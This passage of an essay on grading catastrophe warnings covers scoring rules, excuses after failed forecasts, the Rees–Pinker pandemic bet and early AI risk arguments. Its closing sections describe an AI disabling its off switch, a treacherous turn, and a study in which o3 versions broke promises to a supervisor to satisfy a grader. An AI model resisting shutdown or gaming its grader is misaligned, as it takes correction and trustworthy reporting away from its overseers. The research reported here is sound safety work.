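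If such a score is proper, the penalty for saying "50 percent" must be less than half a point. Someone who believes 50 percent but says zero expects to lose half a point, so the honest answer can't lose more than that, and Oddie shows that it can't lose exactly that either. Suppose one forecaster is certain of hot and dry, while another splits evenly between hot and dry and cold and rainy, and each of those possibilities is one mistake away from the truth. On the statements "it will be hot" and "it will be rainy", the certain forecaster gets one right and the other completely wrong, for a total penalty of 1. The forecaster who splits says 50 percent to both and loses less than 1 in total. A proper score therefore rates the split forecast better, which violates the closeness principle.

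A grader might try to avoid this trouble by giving no weight to the statements that cause it. If the weights don't depend on the truth, Oddie shows that only "hot if and only if rainy", which Miller called Minnesotan, and its opposite can have any weight. But suppose the truth is hot and rainy. A forecaster who is certain of hot and dry is then completely wrong about "hot if and only if rainy", while one who splits between hot and dry and cold and dry gives it 50 percent. The split scores better again, although it puts half its probability on the possibility furthest from the truth. If the weights do depend on the truth, Oddie adds a second principle, that replacing an outcome with one closer to the truth always improves the score. A similar argument then shows that two weights must both be zero, although one is supposed to be larger than the other.

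Oddie considers dropping the limit on how bad a score can be, as in the logarithmic score. That makes things worse, because a false forecast made with certainty can then get an infinitely bad score, however close it was to the truth. He leaves open whether a total that isn't a weighted sum might work, but thinks it unlikely.

The ranked probability score violates the closeness principle too. Suppose the embankment could fail in any decade from the 2020s to the 2050s, and it fails in the 2030s. An engineer who was certain of the 2020s scores 1/3. One who gave 50 percent each to the 2020s and the 2040s gets a better score, 1/6, although both put all their probability one decade from the truth.

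Some philosophers take results like this as a reason to give up the principle and keep proper scoring. Schoenfield (2022), in *Accuracy and Verisimilitude*, imagines a solar system with three planets. One person is certain that there are four, and another gives 50 percent each to two and four. Every guess is off by one, but she points out that a grader who cares about closeness can also care about how evenly people spread their probability over falsehoods. She proposes a weaker principle for forecasts that are identical except that they swap the probabilities of two outcomes, where one outcome is wrong in every way the other is and in another way too. The forecast that gives the larger probability to the closer outcome should score better. A strictly proper version of the Brier score satisfies this principle. McCutcheon (2020), in *A Note on Verisimilitude and Accuracy*, showed that for any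 set of possibilities, some proper score rewards closeness, which Schoenfield had left open.

Dunn (2018), in *Accuracy, Verisimilitude, and Scoring Rules*, rejects the principle more directly, arguing that becoming certain of one particular falsehood is a mistake in itself. This seems right for warnings, because the engineer who was wrongly certain that the catastrophe would come in the 2020s claimed to know more than the one who hedged.

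Dunn's own solution is to give extra weight to the statements people care about. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10 percent chance that it will be both rainy and windy, and 30 percent each to rain alone, wind alone and neither. They then rule out "neither" and scale up the rest to about 14, 43 and 43 percent. It turns out both rainy and windy. Their probabilities of rain and of wind have each risen from 40 to 57 percent, which is an improvement for anyone who cares about rain and wind separately. But their probability that rain and wind would come together or not at all has fallen from 40 to 14 percent, so the forecast is worse for anyone who cares about that. Whether the forecast has improved therefore depends on which statements get the extra weight.

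Mărginean also doubts the closeness principle, but tries to block the proof itself by scoring only mutually exclusive outcomes and setting the weights after the truth is known. In the weather example, this works if probability placed on the two near outcomes carries no separate penalty, but the resulting score is improper. Suppose the truth and the furthest outcome have equal weight, and a forecaster believes that hot and rainy has a 40 percent chance and each of the other three outcomes has a 20 percent chance. They would expect a better score if they reported 47 percent for hot and rainy, 13 percent for cold and dry, and 20 percent for each of the others.

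Schoenfield gives an example of how credit for near misses can tempt people to believe something their evidence rules out. Suppose someone's evidence supports a 90 percent chance of eight planets and a 10 percent chance of one, and rules out every other number. If there are eight, moving the 10 percent from one planet to seven would put it closer to the truth, even though the evidence rules out seven. People who warn of catastrophe face the same temptation whenever they think the danger will be either enormous or nonexistent, because a moderate estimate will look closer to the truth than the wrong extreme.

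Douven thinks improper scores can be acceptable after the event. A television network choosing a weather forecaster could apply one to the candidates' old forecasts, because the candidates couldn't have written those forecasts to suit it. Similarly, nobody in 1968 could have worded a famine forecast to suit a scheme that graders invented later. Most old warnings also give no probabilities, so a proper score would be hard to apply to them. With old warnings, the opportunity for manipulation comes after the outcome is known.

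### Excuses after the event

The simplest way to claim credit for a failed dated warning is to say that the prediction was right but has not come true yet. Ehrlich used this "off-on-timing" defence when he compared Simon to someone falling past the tenth floor. Tetlock heard it and other excuses from political experts. A summary of his book *Expert Political Judgment* by CXO Advisory, an investment research site, lists it with two others, that the event nearly happened and that the forecaster had bad luck. Collins adds a fourth, "I made the right mistake", meaning that it was better to be safe than sorry.

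| Defence | What the Fenmoor engineer might claim in 2021 | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Off on timing | The main embankment will still fail | Seepage readings that are still rising, and a new deadline |
| Close call | It almost failed in 2019 | Photographs of a channel most of the way through |
| Bad luck | An unexpected drought kept the reservoir low | Records of the water level |
| Right mistake | A false alarm is better than a drowned town | Nothing about the dam |

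A grade for accuracy shouldn't excuse exaggerating a risk to get people's attention. An engineer who believed the chance was 30 percent but said 70 percent for that reason misreported their belief, which proper scoring is meant to discourage. They could have said 30 percent and added that the town should act anyway.

Tetlock examined the close-call defence in *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief-System Defenses* (1998), partly by going back to experts who had made forecasts about the Soviet Union, South Africa and Canada. Experts who liked simple theories and firm answers were especially willing to accept that history had almost taken another course when this protected their forecasts, and especially unwilling when it threatened a theory they used to explain the past.

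In Quebec's 1995 referendum, voters rejected independence by about one percentage point. Anyone who had predicted that Canada would break up could fairly defend the forecast as almost right. Those who had predicted that Canada would survive were just as close to being wrong, but people whose forecasts come true rarely volunteer this.

Experts who explain away a failure have less reason to change their minds. Tetlock divided his experts into hedgehogs, who know one big thing and apply it everywhere, and foxes, who know many small things and distrust grand theories. Collins reports that when events surprised them, foxes changed their beliefs by about 59 percent of the amount their own earlier odds required, and hedgehogs by 19 percent. If a failed prediction should have cut an expert's confidence in a theory from 80 to 50 percent, a typical fox would have dropped to about 62 percent and a typical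 hedgehog to about 74. In some exercises, hedgehogs became more confident after being wrong.

Some hedgehogs offered a broader version of the off-on-timing defence, arguing that the questions covered too short a period and that the long-term direction of the world was clear even if particular events were not. But Collins recounts that they disagreed about the direction. At most a few of them could have been right in the long run, yet all of them could use the same excuse.

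The defence is sometimes true. The Parkfield earthquake did eventually come, but it did little to support the theory that earthquakes come at regular intervals, because one would probably have struck by then even if they came at random.

When a warner says a failed forecast was only early, it is fair to treat that claim as a new forecast and keep the old failure on the record. Suppose someone gives a disaster a 70 percent chance of happening within ten years, repeats the forecast for each of the next two decades, and is right only in the third. The three Brier scores are 0.49, 0.49 and 0.09, an average of 0.36. That is worse than the 0.25 for saying 50 percent every time, but better than the 0.49 average after two failures. Counting only the third forecast would give a score of 0.09 and reward the warner for repeating the forecast until it came true.

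### Giving everyone the same excuse

In his 2005 book, Tetlock adjusted the scoring to help hedgehogs who argued that their predictions had nearly come true or that they had made the right mistake. According to Collins, none of the adjustments closed the gap between hedgehogs' and foxes' scores.

The effect of leniency depends on who receives it. In an invented example, two forecasters each predict ten events. A bold one says 90 percent every time and is right five times. A cautious one says 70 percent every time and is right six times. A grader who accepts that an event almost happened counts the outcome as 0.5 instead of 0, and one who accepts that an event almost didn't happen counts it as 0.5 instead of 1.

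| Allowance | Bold forecaster | Cautious forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Two failures each count as close calls | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Two failures and two successes each count as close calls | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| Three of the bold forecaster's failures count as close calls, and none of the cautious one's | 0.22 | 0.25 |

The scores are average Brier scores, so lower is better. Forgiving two failures each helps the bold forecaster more, because bold failures are penalized more heavily, but the gap narrows only from 0.16 to 0.12. Treating lucky successes the same way widens it back to 0.16. The bold forecaster comes out ahead only in the last row, where the grader forgives that forecaster and not the other. Tetlock's experts did almost exactly this when they excused themselves and hardly ever excused others.

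Long Now Foundation (2007) reports that hedgehogs occasionally got the most far-fetched predictions right, including civil war in Yugoslavia, Iraq's invasion of Kuwait and the collapse of the internet bubble. Because their errors partly cancel out, the average of all the hedgehogs' forecasts was about as accurate as the average of the foxes', and beat 95 percent of individual hedgehogs. A government collecting warnings might therefore benefit from listening to many hedgehogs. But a grader who credits hedgehogs for their successes also has to count their failed predictions, which included a global depression, a nuclear attack by a developing country and a Dow Jones index of 36,000, long before it reached that level.

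### Hindsight in the grader

Graders can distort a warning even when they don't want to favour the person who made it. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff asked people to read about little-known historical events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas in Nepal, and to judge how likely each of several endings had been. He told some groups that a particular ending had occurred, with a different ending for each group. Each group tended to rate the ending it had heard as more likely than did people who had heard none. The effect, which psychologists call hindsight bias, persisted when people were asked to answer as if they didn't know the ending.

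The bias also affects memory. Many of Tetlock's experts recalled giving higher probabilities to what happened than they had, though foxes did this less. Tetlock observed that it is hard to persuade people they were wrong if they remember being right. A warner's later account of what a warning meant is therefore poor evidence, even when sincere.

Hindsight can raise or lower the credit a warner receives. Suppose that before a disaster, a fair reader would have interpreted the warner as giving it a 20 percent chance and the sceptics as giving it 2 percent, a ratio of 10 to 1. Afterwards the disaster seems predictable, and the reader raises these figures to 40 and 10 percent. The ratio drops to 4 to 1, and the warner loses credit. If the reader instead raises only the warner's figure to 40 percent, the ratio doubles to 20 to 1, and the warner gains credit. A grader therefore can't correct for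 hindsight by deducting a fixed amount.

### How well the safeguards work

The obvious safeguard is to have someone other than the forecaster do the grading. Kurzweil graded his own predictions far more generously than Armstrong's volunteers did, and self-interest probably explains some of the gap. But outside graders still have hindsight, and they disagree with one another, as Armstrong's two groups did. Using more than one group helps mainly because their disagreement shows how uncertain the grade is.

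Another safeguard is to show graders the real outcome alongside decoys, which are outcomes that could have happened but didn't, and ask how well the warning fits each. At Fenmoor, the decoys might be a flood caused by an earthquake, one caused by water pouring over the top in a storm, and an ordinary decade with no flood. Suppose graders rate the engineer's warning 7 out of 10 for fit with the real flood and an average of 3 for the decoys. A rival warning that "ageing infrastructure will fail us" gets 8 for the real flood and 7 for the decoys. The rival warning fits the real flood better, but it scores only one point above its decoy average, compared with four for the engineer's. The decoy scores give graders a no-skill baseline for vague language, which they would otherwise have to judge by instinct.

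Comparing a warning with decoy outcomes works only if graders don't know which outcome is real. Fischhoff could use an obscure war, but nobody can find adults who have never heard of a recent global disaster. Graders who know the answer could still rate how well the warning fits each decoy, though hindsight would probably bias their ratings. Whoever writes the decoys can also influence the grade. Absurd decoys make any warning look precise, and decoys that differ from the real event only in a trivial detail make every warning look vague. To limit this influence, a warner and a critic could each write half of the decoys.

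Vivid alternatives can mislead graders too. When Tetlock asked experts whether Canada would break up, their probabilities for the basic outcomes added up to 100 percent. When he divided the outcomes into scenarios with different election results, referendum results and economic conditions, the probabilities added up to 158 percent on average, and to 209 percent among foxes. Even after he made them adjust the figures to total 100 percent, the foxes' forecasts were no more accurate than the hedgehogs'. A grader who studies many detailed ways a disaster could have happened may likewise come to think that it nearly happened in all of them. It is safer to ask for one overall probability before going into the details.

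Giving those who doubted a warning the same leniency as the person who made it takes less effort than either of these safeguards and is probably more useful. If the engineer gets credit because the main embankment almost failed in 2019, a sceptic who called the whole dam safe should get some credit if an inspection planned for the week after the 2023 flood would have found the leak in the side embankment. Similarly, if the grader allows three extra years for the engineer's flood to arrive, a sceptic who said that the dam would last until 2025 should count as almost right, since a forecast of survival can also be too late by up to three years.

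A grader can check for equal leniency by writing each allowance as a general rule, without saying who benefits, and then applying it to both sides. "Count an event within three years of the stated date" passes this test, but "count an event that shows the underlying concern was sound" doesn't, because the sceptic can't make an equivalent claim. Close calls are harder to treat equally. After a disaster, investigators may well find an inspection that could have prevented it, which gives the sceptic evidence of a close call. When a dam stands for another year, usually nobody checks how close it came to failing, so a warner whose disaster almost happened may have no evidence of it. The grader can apply the same standard of proof to both, but the warner will sometimes find it harder to meet.

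## Pandemic warnings and COVID-19

The pandemic warnings of the years before 2020 varied, though they are easy to remember as one prediction that somebody would build a deadly germ. Some forecasters did predict roughly that, others thought a natural virus more likely, and some organisations rehearsed for a natural virus without predicting anything.

### What people warned of

In 2002 Martin Rees predicted that "bioterror or bioerror will lead to one million casualties in a single event", within six months starting no later than 31 December 2020. By "bioerror" he meant an accident with the same effect as a terrorist attack. He argued that biotechnology was advancing so quickly that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause a biological catastrophe. He worried about both organised terrorists and lone individuals with the mindset of people who write computer viruses.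 He thought governments could not enforce rules on the technology, just as they could not enforce drug laws.

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, asked participants at an Oxford conference to guess the chance of various disasters before 2100. The median guesses for natural and engineered pandemics were very different.

| Deaths in the single biggest pandemic | Natural | Engineered |
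|---|---|---|
| At least 1 million | 60 percent | 30 percent |
| At least 1 billion | 5 percent | 10 percent |
| Everyone | 0.05 percent | 2 percent |

COVID-19 belongs in the first row, where the survey's participants thought a natural pandemic was twice as likely as an engineered one. They thought an engineered pandemic was more likely only for disasters hundreds of times worse. Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to treat the results with caution. The survey was informal, and Sandberg and Bostrom left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero.

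The participants may even have underestimated natural pandemics. Influenza pandemics in 1918, 1957 and 1968 each killed roughly a million people or more. If such pandemics occur at random three times a century, the chance of at least one between the conference and 2100 is about 94 percent, above the participants' median guess of 60 percent.

Ord's figures of 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 10,000 for natural ones cover only irreversible catastrophes. *Exaggerating the risks* quotes his main reason for the low natural figure, which is that humans and similar species have survived for a very long time. He thinks this rules out a natural extinction risk above 0.1 percent per century, which is ten times his figure for natural pandemics. The fossil record can't provide an upper limit for engineered pandemics because it contains no engineered germs.

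In October 2019 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation held a pandemic exercise in New York called Event 201. Officials and business leaders had to respond to a fictional coronavirus that passed from bats to pigs on Brazilian farms, and then to people. People with mild symptoms spread it, no vaccine was available in the first year, and the scenario ended after 18 months with 65 million dead. Event 201 involved no probabilities, and when COVID-19 appeared a few weeks later, the Johns Hopkins team said that the exercise had not been a prediction.

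### The bet between Rees and Pinker

Rees posted his prediction on Long Bets, a website where people stake money on forecasts and the winnings go to charity. Pinker took the other side in 2017, for $400. Under the terms, casualties should ideally mean victims who needed hospital treatment, and deaths the germ caused only indirectly did not count. The count would be the highest number given by any of several health bodies, including WHO.

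Pinker argued that people overestimate the likelihood of a disaster they can easily imagine, and that pessimists get a reputation for seriousness while optimists look complacent. He knew of only two successful cases of bioterrorism. A cult had made 751 people ill without killing anyone, and someone had mailed anthrax to American offices, killing five. An accidental leak from a Soviet weapons laboratory had killed another 66. Rees was predicting something more than a thousand times larger than any of these. Pinker added that few people want senseless destruction, that fewer still could engineer a superbug, and that complicated plots tend to go wrong.

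Rees replied that a long run of gradual progress is a poor guide to rare extreme events, which account for most of the risk. In finance, one crash can wipe out many years of steady gains. Rees and Pinker agreed in a joint article, *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021), that pandemics have a "thick tail", meaning that very large ones are unlikely but not astronomically so. Rees said he had fervently hoped to lose the bet.

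COVID-19 easily passed the bet's threshold. The science writer Ridley counts at least half a million confirmed deaths by the end of June 2020 and another 1.4 million by December, so deaths alone exceeded a million within six months. But Rees had worded the bet to exclude natural pandemics, and Pinker would not have accepted it otherwise. The only open question was therefore whether the virus came from a laboratory.

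The bet came due in the first week of January 2021. Most experts then thought the virus had jumped from animals, which would have made Pinker the winner. Rees and Pinker immediately agreed by email to wait, because neither thought the evidence could rule out a leak from the Wuhan Institute of Virology. By June they were glad they had waited, because the journalist Nicholas Wade had argued that the institute was altering viruses to make them more dangerous, and President Biden had ordered American intelligence agencies to report on the origin within 90 days. They still thought most experts favoured an animal origin, and warned that their bet might never be settled. That month The Star's *The next global disaster is on its way, and we aren’t ready* (2021) declared Rees the winner anyway.

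In 2022 Rees and Pinker adopted a rule under which, according to Ridley, Rees would win if at least two of 11 listed public health agencies had said by the end of 2024 that COVID-19 more likely than not began with a laboratory leak. Pinker (2024), in *Betting men*, explains that their original terms were too vague to settle the bet because neither man had expected events to be so ambiguous. They took the rule from a question on the forecasting website Metaculus, *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020). It resolved "No" in January 2025, so Pinker won.

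The rule produced a definite answer by replacing the question of where the virus came from with the question of what a list of agencies had said about it. Ridley pointed out that most of the agencies had never expressed a view on the origin, that the Chinese one would never blame a Chinese laboratory, and that Public Health England no longer existed. Their silence is therefore weak evidence about the virus's origin. The FBI and the American Department of Energy favoured a laboratory leak, but they weren't on the list.

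Just before the deadline, Ridley asked Rees and Pinker what they thought. Rees said that the odds had shifted towards a laboratory origin. Pinker put the chance of a leak at 60 percent, although he expected to win the bet. In his letter, he said that arguments on both sides had influenced him and accepted that winning would not settle the scientific question. A strict grader can record Pinker as the winner and leave Rees's prediction ungraded.

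### What officials think about the origin

American intelligence agencies have been divided over the origin of COVID-19 since their first review. In 2021, four favoured an animal origin with low confidence and one favoured a laboratory origin with moderate confidence, Dawn reported. By 2023, five bodies favoured a natural origin, two favoured a laboratory origin, and the CIA and one other were undecided, according to Worthy News' *U.S. intelligence report suggests government divided on COVID-19 lab leak theory*. All of them still considered both origins plausible, ProPublica noted. In January 2025, the CIA favoured a laboratory origin, but with low confidence, according to Klepper's *CIA now believes COVID most likely originated from a lab* (2025).

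The expert panel that reported to WHO in June 2025 leaned towards an animal origin for COVID-19 but gave no probability. China had not given the panel hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals on sale in Wuhan's markets, or information about work and safety at the city's laboratories. WHO had also asked other governments for their intelligence reports but did not get access to them, according to CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring*.

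The Trump administration treats the origin of COVID-19 as settled. The full title of the White House web page *Lab Leak* (2025) calls a leak the true origin. In June 2026 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence declassified nearly 400 pages of records, and its *Press Releases 2026* (2026) described research at the Wuhan institute as "now widely viewed as the source" of an accidental leak.

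The most important of the declassified records is a May 2020 assessment by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American government research centre. Its analysts found that the Wuhan institute had everything it would have needed to modify a coronavirus and release it by accident. But they gave equal weight to three possibilities, according to U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab’s conditions were ripe*: a modified virus leaked, a natural virus leaked, or a natural virus spread to people without any laboratory involvement. This does not establish that an accident happened. The intelligence agencies remained divided even after the records were released, according to The Statesman's *Tulsi Gabbard releases declassified COVID-19 files alleging Fauci shaped virus-origin assessments*.

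More evidence on COVID-19's origins may come out. In *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records*, Kamb (2026) reported in November that a retired CIA officer disputed ODNI's claim that it could release no more records. The officer said the intelligence reports were still readable after redaction.

The Livermore analysts' three possibilities matter for grading because a virus that leaked from a laboratory need not have been engineered. Rees and Pinker agreed that any laboratory origin would make Rees the winner, so he would be right in two of the three cases. The 2008 survey's estimate for engineered pandemics would be borne out in only one, which also has the least official support. Most American agencies judged in 2021 that the virus was not genetically engineered, and Health Policy Watch reported that the WHO panel found deliberate manipulation "largely unsupported".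 A warning about careless laboratories is therefore more likely to prove right than one about engineered germs.

### Two claims in one warning

In his warning, Rees claimed that biotechnology would cause the disaster. He also claimed, mostly implicitly, that unprepared societies would fail to contain a dangerous disease once it was spreading.

COVID-19 supported the second claim, whatever the origin of the virus. In Britain, for example, the official inquiry found that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. But Pinker accepted this claim too. He and Rees agreed in 2021 that natural pandemics are an ever-present threat, probably a growing one because of crowding and air travel. Rees therefore earns no credit over Pinker for the second claim.

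If the virus came from animals, it would be too generous to call Rees's mechanism right, because his argument depended on growing access to biotechnology. The disease spread just as an engineered one would have, but that doesn't make the mechanism right. Water from Fenmoor Dam would likewise run downhill whether an earthquake or seepage destroyed the dam.

A laboratory origin would support Rees's mechanism, though perhaps not all of it. He had written about thousands of people with dangerous skills, including disturbed loners, whereas the Wuhan institute was a professional laboratory. His term "bioerror" by definition includes mistakes at such a laboratory. But if the staff had only collected a natural virus and let it escape, the accident would have more to do with poor safety than with the new powers that worried Rees. A fair mark for mechanism would be between half and full credit, depending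 on whether the staff had modified the virus.

### Grading without knowing the origin

A grader can compare Rees with a sceptic even while the origin of COVID-19 is in dispute. Neither Rees nor Pinker stated a probability, so these figures are invented. Suppose Rees gave a laboratory-made disaster a 50 percent chance by the deadline, as equal stakes would suggest, and the sceptic gave it 5 percent. Suppose both also gave a natural pandemic of the same size a 12 percent chance, independent of whether a laboratory-made disaster occurred.

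Exactly one such pandemic happened. Rees's probabilities imply a 44 percent chance (0.50 × 0.88) of only a laboratory pandemic and a 6 percent chance (0.50 × 0.12) of only a natural one. The sceptic's imply 4.4 and 11.4 percent. If nothing were known about the virus's origin, the likelihood ratio would be (44 + 6) ÷ (4.4 + 11.4), or 3.2 in Rees's favour. Evidence about the virus changes how much weight each kind should get.

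| Evidence about the origin | Likelihood ratio for Rees over the sceptic |
|---|---|
| Proves a laboratory leak | 10 |
| Favours neither origin | 3.2 |
| Favours animals by 10 to 1 | 0.88 |
| Proves an animal origin | 0.53 |

On these figures, Rees comes out ahead unless the evidence favours an animal origin by more than about 7 to 1. He would gain far more from a proven leak than he would lose from a proven animal origin, because he made the riskier prediction.

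The evidence in the table has to come from the virus, the market and the laboratory, not from anyone's overall opinion. People who found Rees's argument convincing before 2020 were already inclined to suspect a laboratory. If they cite that suspicion as evidence that Rees was right, they are counting his argument twice. Pinker's 60 percent can't go straight into the calculation either, because it includes what he already believed about laboratory accidents.

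The survey's 60 percent estimate for a natural pandemic killing at least a million people by 2100 is simpler to grade. If the COVID-19 virus came from animals, that event has happened and the estimate gets a Brier score of 0.16. But if the participants thought the risk was the same every year, their estimate implies only about a 12 percent chance by the end of 2020, while a simple base rate of three pandemics a century implies 31 percent. COVID-19 would then favour the base rate over the participants' estimate by more than 2 to 1, even though the event they called likely had happened. If the virus leaked from a laboratory, the question about natural pandemics stays open until 2100.

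### No test of extinction

COVID-19 can't show whether Ord's figures were right. 80,000 Hours' *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks* says a biological disaster starts to threaten civilisation when it kills roughly 10 percent of humanity, or about 780 million people in 2020. Even a COVID-19 death toll of 20 million would be about a fortieth of that. People could have expected a pandemic like COVID-19 whether they put the chance of extinction from an engineered germ at 1 in 30 or 1 in a million.

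Proof that the COVID-19 virus leaked from a laboratory would show that laboratory accidents can start pandemics, and it should raise estimates of how often such accidents happen. To estimate the risk of extinction, a forecaster would still have to judge how much deadlier a germ could be and whether anyone would create it, and COVID-19 provides little evidence about either.

### Grades under all five methods

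The table below gives Rees's prediction and the Event 201 scenario two grades each, one for each possible origin of COVID-19. It leaves out Ord's figures because every grade would be "not tested".

Under strict scoring, Event 201 gets no grade because its organisers weren't predicting anything. Rees's grade depends only on whether his prediction was true, not on the rule used to settle the bet.

Grading by closeness ignores the cause, so Rees gets the same mark whatever caused the pandemic. His date and his minimum of a million casualties were both right. But if natural pandemics of that size come three times a century, an uninformed guess that one would occur between 2002 and the end of 2020 had about a 43 percent chance of being right. Subtracting that baseline leaves Rees with 0.57. Event 201 had no date, and its 65 million deaths were far too many. The Star expected the real toll to pass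 5 million by August 2021, or 9 million on a higher estimate. Using the higher figure, Event 201's amplitude mark is the difference of 56 million divided by the average of 37 million, or about 1.5, which is nearly as poor as the Fenmoor engineer's.

Scoring by parts gives each part equal weight. Rees is right on timing and scale whether the coronavirus came from animals or a laboratory, but right on mechanism and form only if it leaked from a laboratory. Event 201 was about how a new virus would overwhelm health systems and economies, and would have worked just as well with a laboratory escape, so it gets full marks for mechanism under either origin. It gets zero for scale and is not scored on timing. Its form is right if the coronavirus came from animals and half right if it didn't.

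A competent planner who had read Rees might have tightened laboratory security, which could have prevented a leak but would not have stopped a virus from a market. After Event 201, the planner might have arranged to make tests and vaccines quickly. Quick tests and vaccines would save the same number of lives under either origin, but those lives would be a smaller share of the avoidable deaths if better security could have prevented the pandemic. Jay Bhattacharya, the head of the American National Institutes of Health, leans towards a leak but said at a lecture that governments should probably prepare for both possible origins, according to the Washington Examiner's *NIH hosts lecture*.

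| Method | Rees, if from animals | Rees, if from a laboratory | Event 201, if from animals | Event 201, if from a laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scoring | False | True | No grade | No grade |
| Closeness | 0.57 | 0.57 | Poor on size, no date | Poor on size, no date |
| Parts | 0.50 | 0.88 to 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Comparison with a sceptic | 0.53 (loses) | 10 (wins) | No probability to compare | No probability to compare |
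| Preparations | Low to middling | High | High | Middling to high |

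## AI warnings and the AI systems that arrived

The origin of today's AI systems is undisputed, unlike that of COVID-19. But the early AI warnings were about machines with a different design, and the catastrophe they predicted hasn't happened. A grader can still check many of the individual claims in those warnings.

### The early warnings

In his 2008 paper *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a chess-playing robot built without special precautions would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. Nobody would have to program these behaviours in, because they would follow from having a goal.

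According to Self-Aware Systems' *Paper on the Basic AI Drives* (2007), a page on Omohundro's own website, self-improving systems will also come to represent their goals as utility functions, and almost all of them will protect those functions from modification. A utility function gives every outcome a number for how desirable it is. In Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), Omohundro explained the need for one with the example of a machine that is supposed to play both chess and checkers and has to decide how much weight to give each. An expected utility maximizer is an agent that always picks the action with the highest average utility under one fixed utility function.

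Later in 2008 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky expected that at some point a single AI project would pull far ahead of the rest of the world, in weeks or hours rather than years, because an AI that could improve its own design would be better at making further improvements. Hanson expected slower progress, shared among many organisations.

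*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) made the case more formally by defending two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a brilliant machine might have no goal except calculating digits of pi. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals will have reason to pursue many of the same intermediate ones. Two years later, Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* added that the rise from roughly human ability to far beyond it would more likely take minutes to a few years than decades. It also described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and stops once it is strong enough to win.

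None of these three tied the danger to a particular year.

### Why different goals lead to the same behaviour

Suppose an AI system has a 90 percent chance of finishing a long task if nobody interrupts it, but there is a 20 percent chance that its operators will switch it off first. Its chance of finishing is then 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 percent. Disabling the off switch would raise that to 90 percent. The arithmetic is the same whether the task is making paper clips or curing a disease. Extra money and computing power would also help with almost any task. An agent is also less likely to achieve its goal if somebody replaces that goal with another.

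Bostrom allowed that an agent might deliberately change its own goals, for example to become a partner others can trust or because part of a goal takes up too much memory.

The 18-point gain is decisive only if an agent cares about nothing but finishing. If it also wants to avoid tampering with the switch, and that matters more to it than the gain, it will leave the switch alone. So the argument shows that agents would have a reason to resist shutdown, but not that this would be their strongest reason. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow made a related criticism in 2024. According to AI Frontiers' summary, he found "grains of truth" in instrumental convergence but thought it a great exaggeration to call catastrophe the default result.

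### Forecast or idealization

The utility maximizer may have been a forecast of what engineers would build, or it may have been an idealization for working out how a goal tends to influence an agent's behavior, much as physicists reason about frictionless surfaces without expecting to find one.

The texts support both readings. Omohundro was describing what self-improving systems would become, so his description need not fit the first powerful systems. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) points out that Bostrom supposed only that a superintelligent AI "could be" programmed with stable and overwhelming final goals. Bostrom also described orthogonality as a claim about what is logically possible.

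But Bostrom wrote in the same 2012 paper that it would be easier to create an AI with a simple goal, such as counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, than one with human-like values and dispositions. As an engineering forecast, this looks wrong for general-purpose systems. Companies built machines with roughly human-like manners by training them on human writing, and nobody has built an equally capable system whose only goal is something like counting sand. Bostrom came close to seeing this possibility when he suggested that an AI copied from a human brain might inherit that person's motives, though he had brain scans in mind rather than text.

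Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that no physical system can be a true utility maximizer, because the calculation is too hard. She uses the term "pseudo-agent" for anything that pushes towards a goal without being a maximizer, including thermostats and people. A pseudo-agent can tend to bring about an outcome without taking every opportunity to do so. An AI that tries to make Walmart profitable might plan and forecast like a good executive, but never think of building technology to manipulate everybody's brains.

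Only part of the warning depends on the AI being a maximizer. A persistent but inconsistent agent would still sometimes have reason to grab resources or get around its controls. But the conclusion that it would turn the solar system into counting equipment no longer follows, because that requires an agent that is never satisfied. A fair grader can therefore treat the maximizer as a detail of form when assessing the milder claims, but not when assessing the claim that disaster was nearly certain.

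### Gaming the measure of success

An AI games its measure of success when it scores well without doing what the score was meant to measure. Bostrom warned in 2014 that a system trained to maximize a reward signal might take control of the signal. Companies now train language models partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores a model's attempts and training strengthens the behavior that scored well.

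A model optimizing for its grader's approval and a model optimizing for what its developers intended will act identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They made two copies each of several versions of OpenAI's o3 model, taken from different stages of one training run. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other on documents in which these preferences were reversed. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, on a task that it couldn't finish without that tool.

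| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 percent | 24 percent | 16 points |
| Late | 87 percent | 9 percent | 78 points |

The late version followed whichever preference it had learned to associate with the grader. In tests of coding style, the model also became more likely to side with the grader during training, while its preferences between other authorities, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little. In an example from Højmark and colleagues' shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a user asked for a random odd number, but the model answered 4 after a stray block of data indicated that a grader would reward even numbers.

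These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the figures don't describe a product anyone could buy. The upward trend appeared on only some tasks. Still, it is the trend one would expect from the warning.

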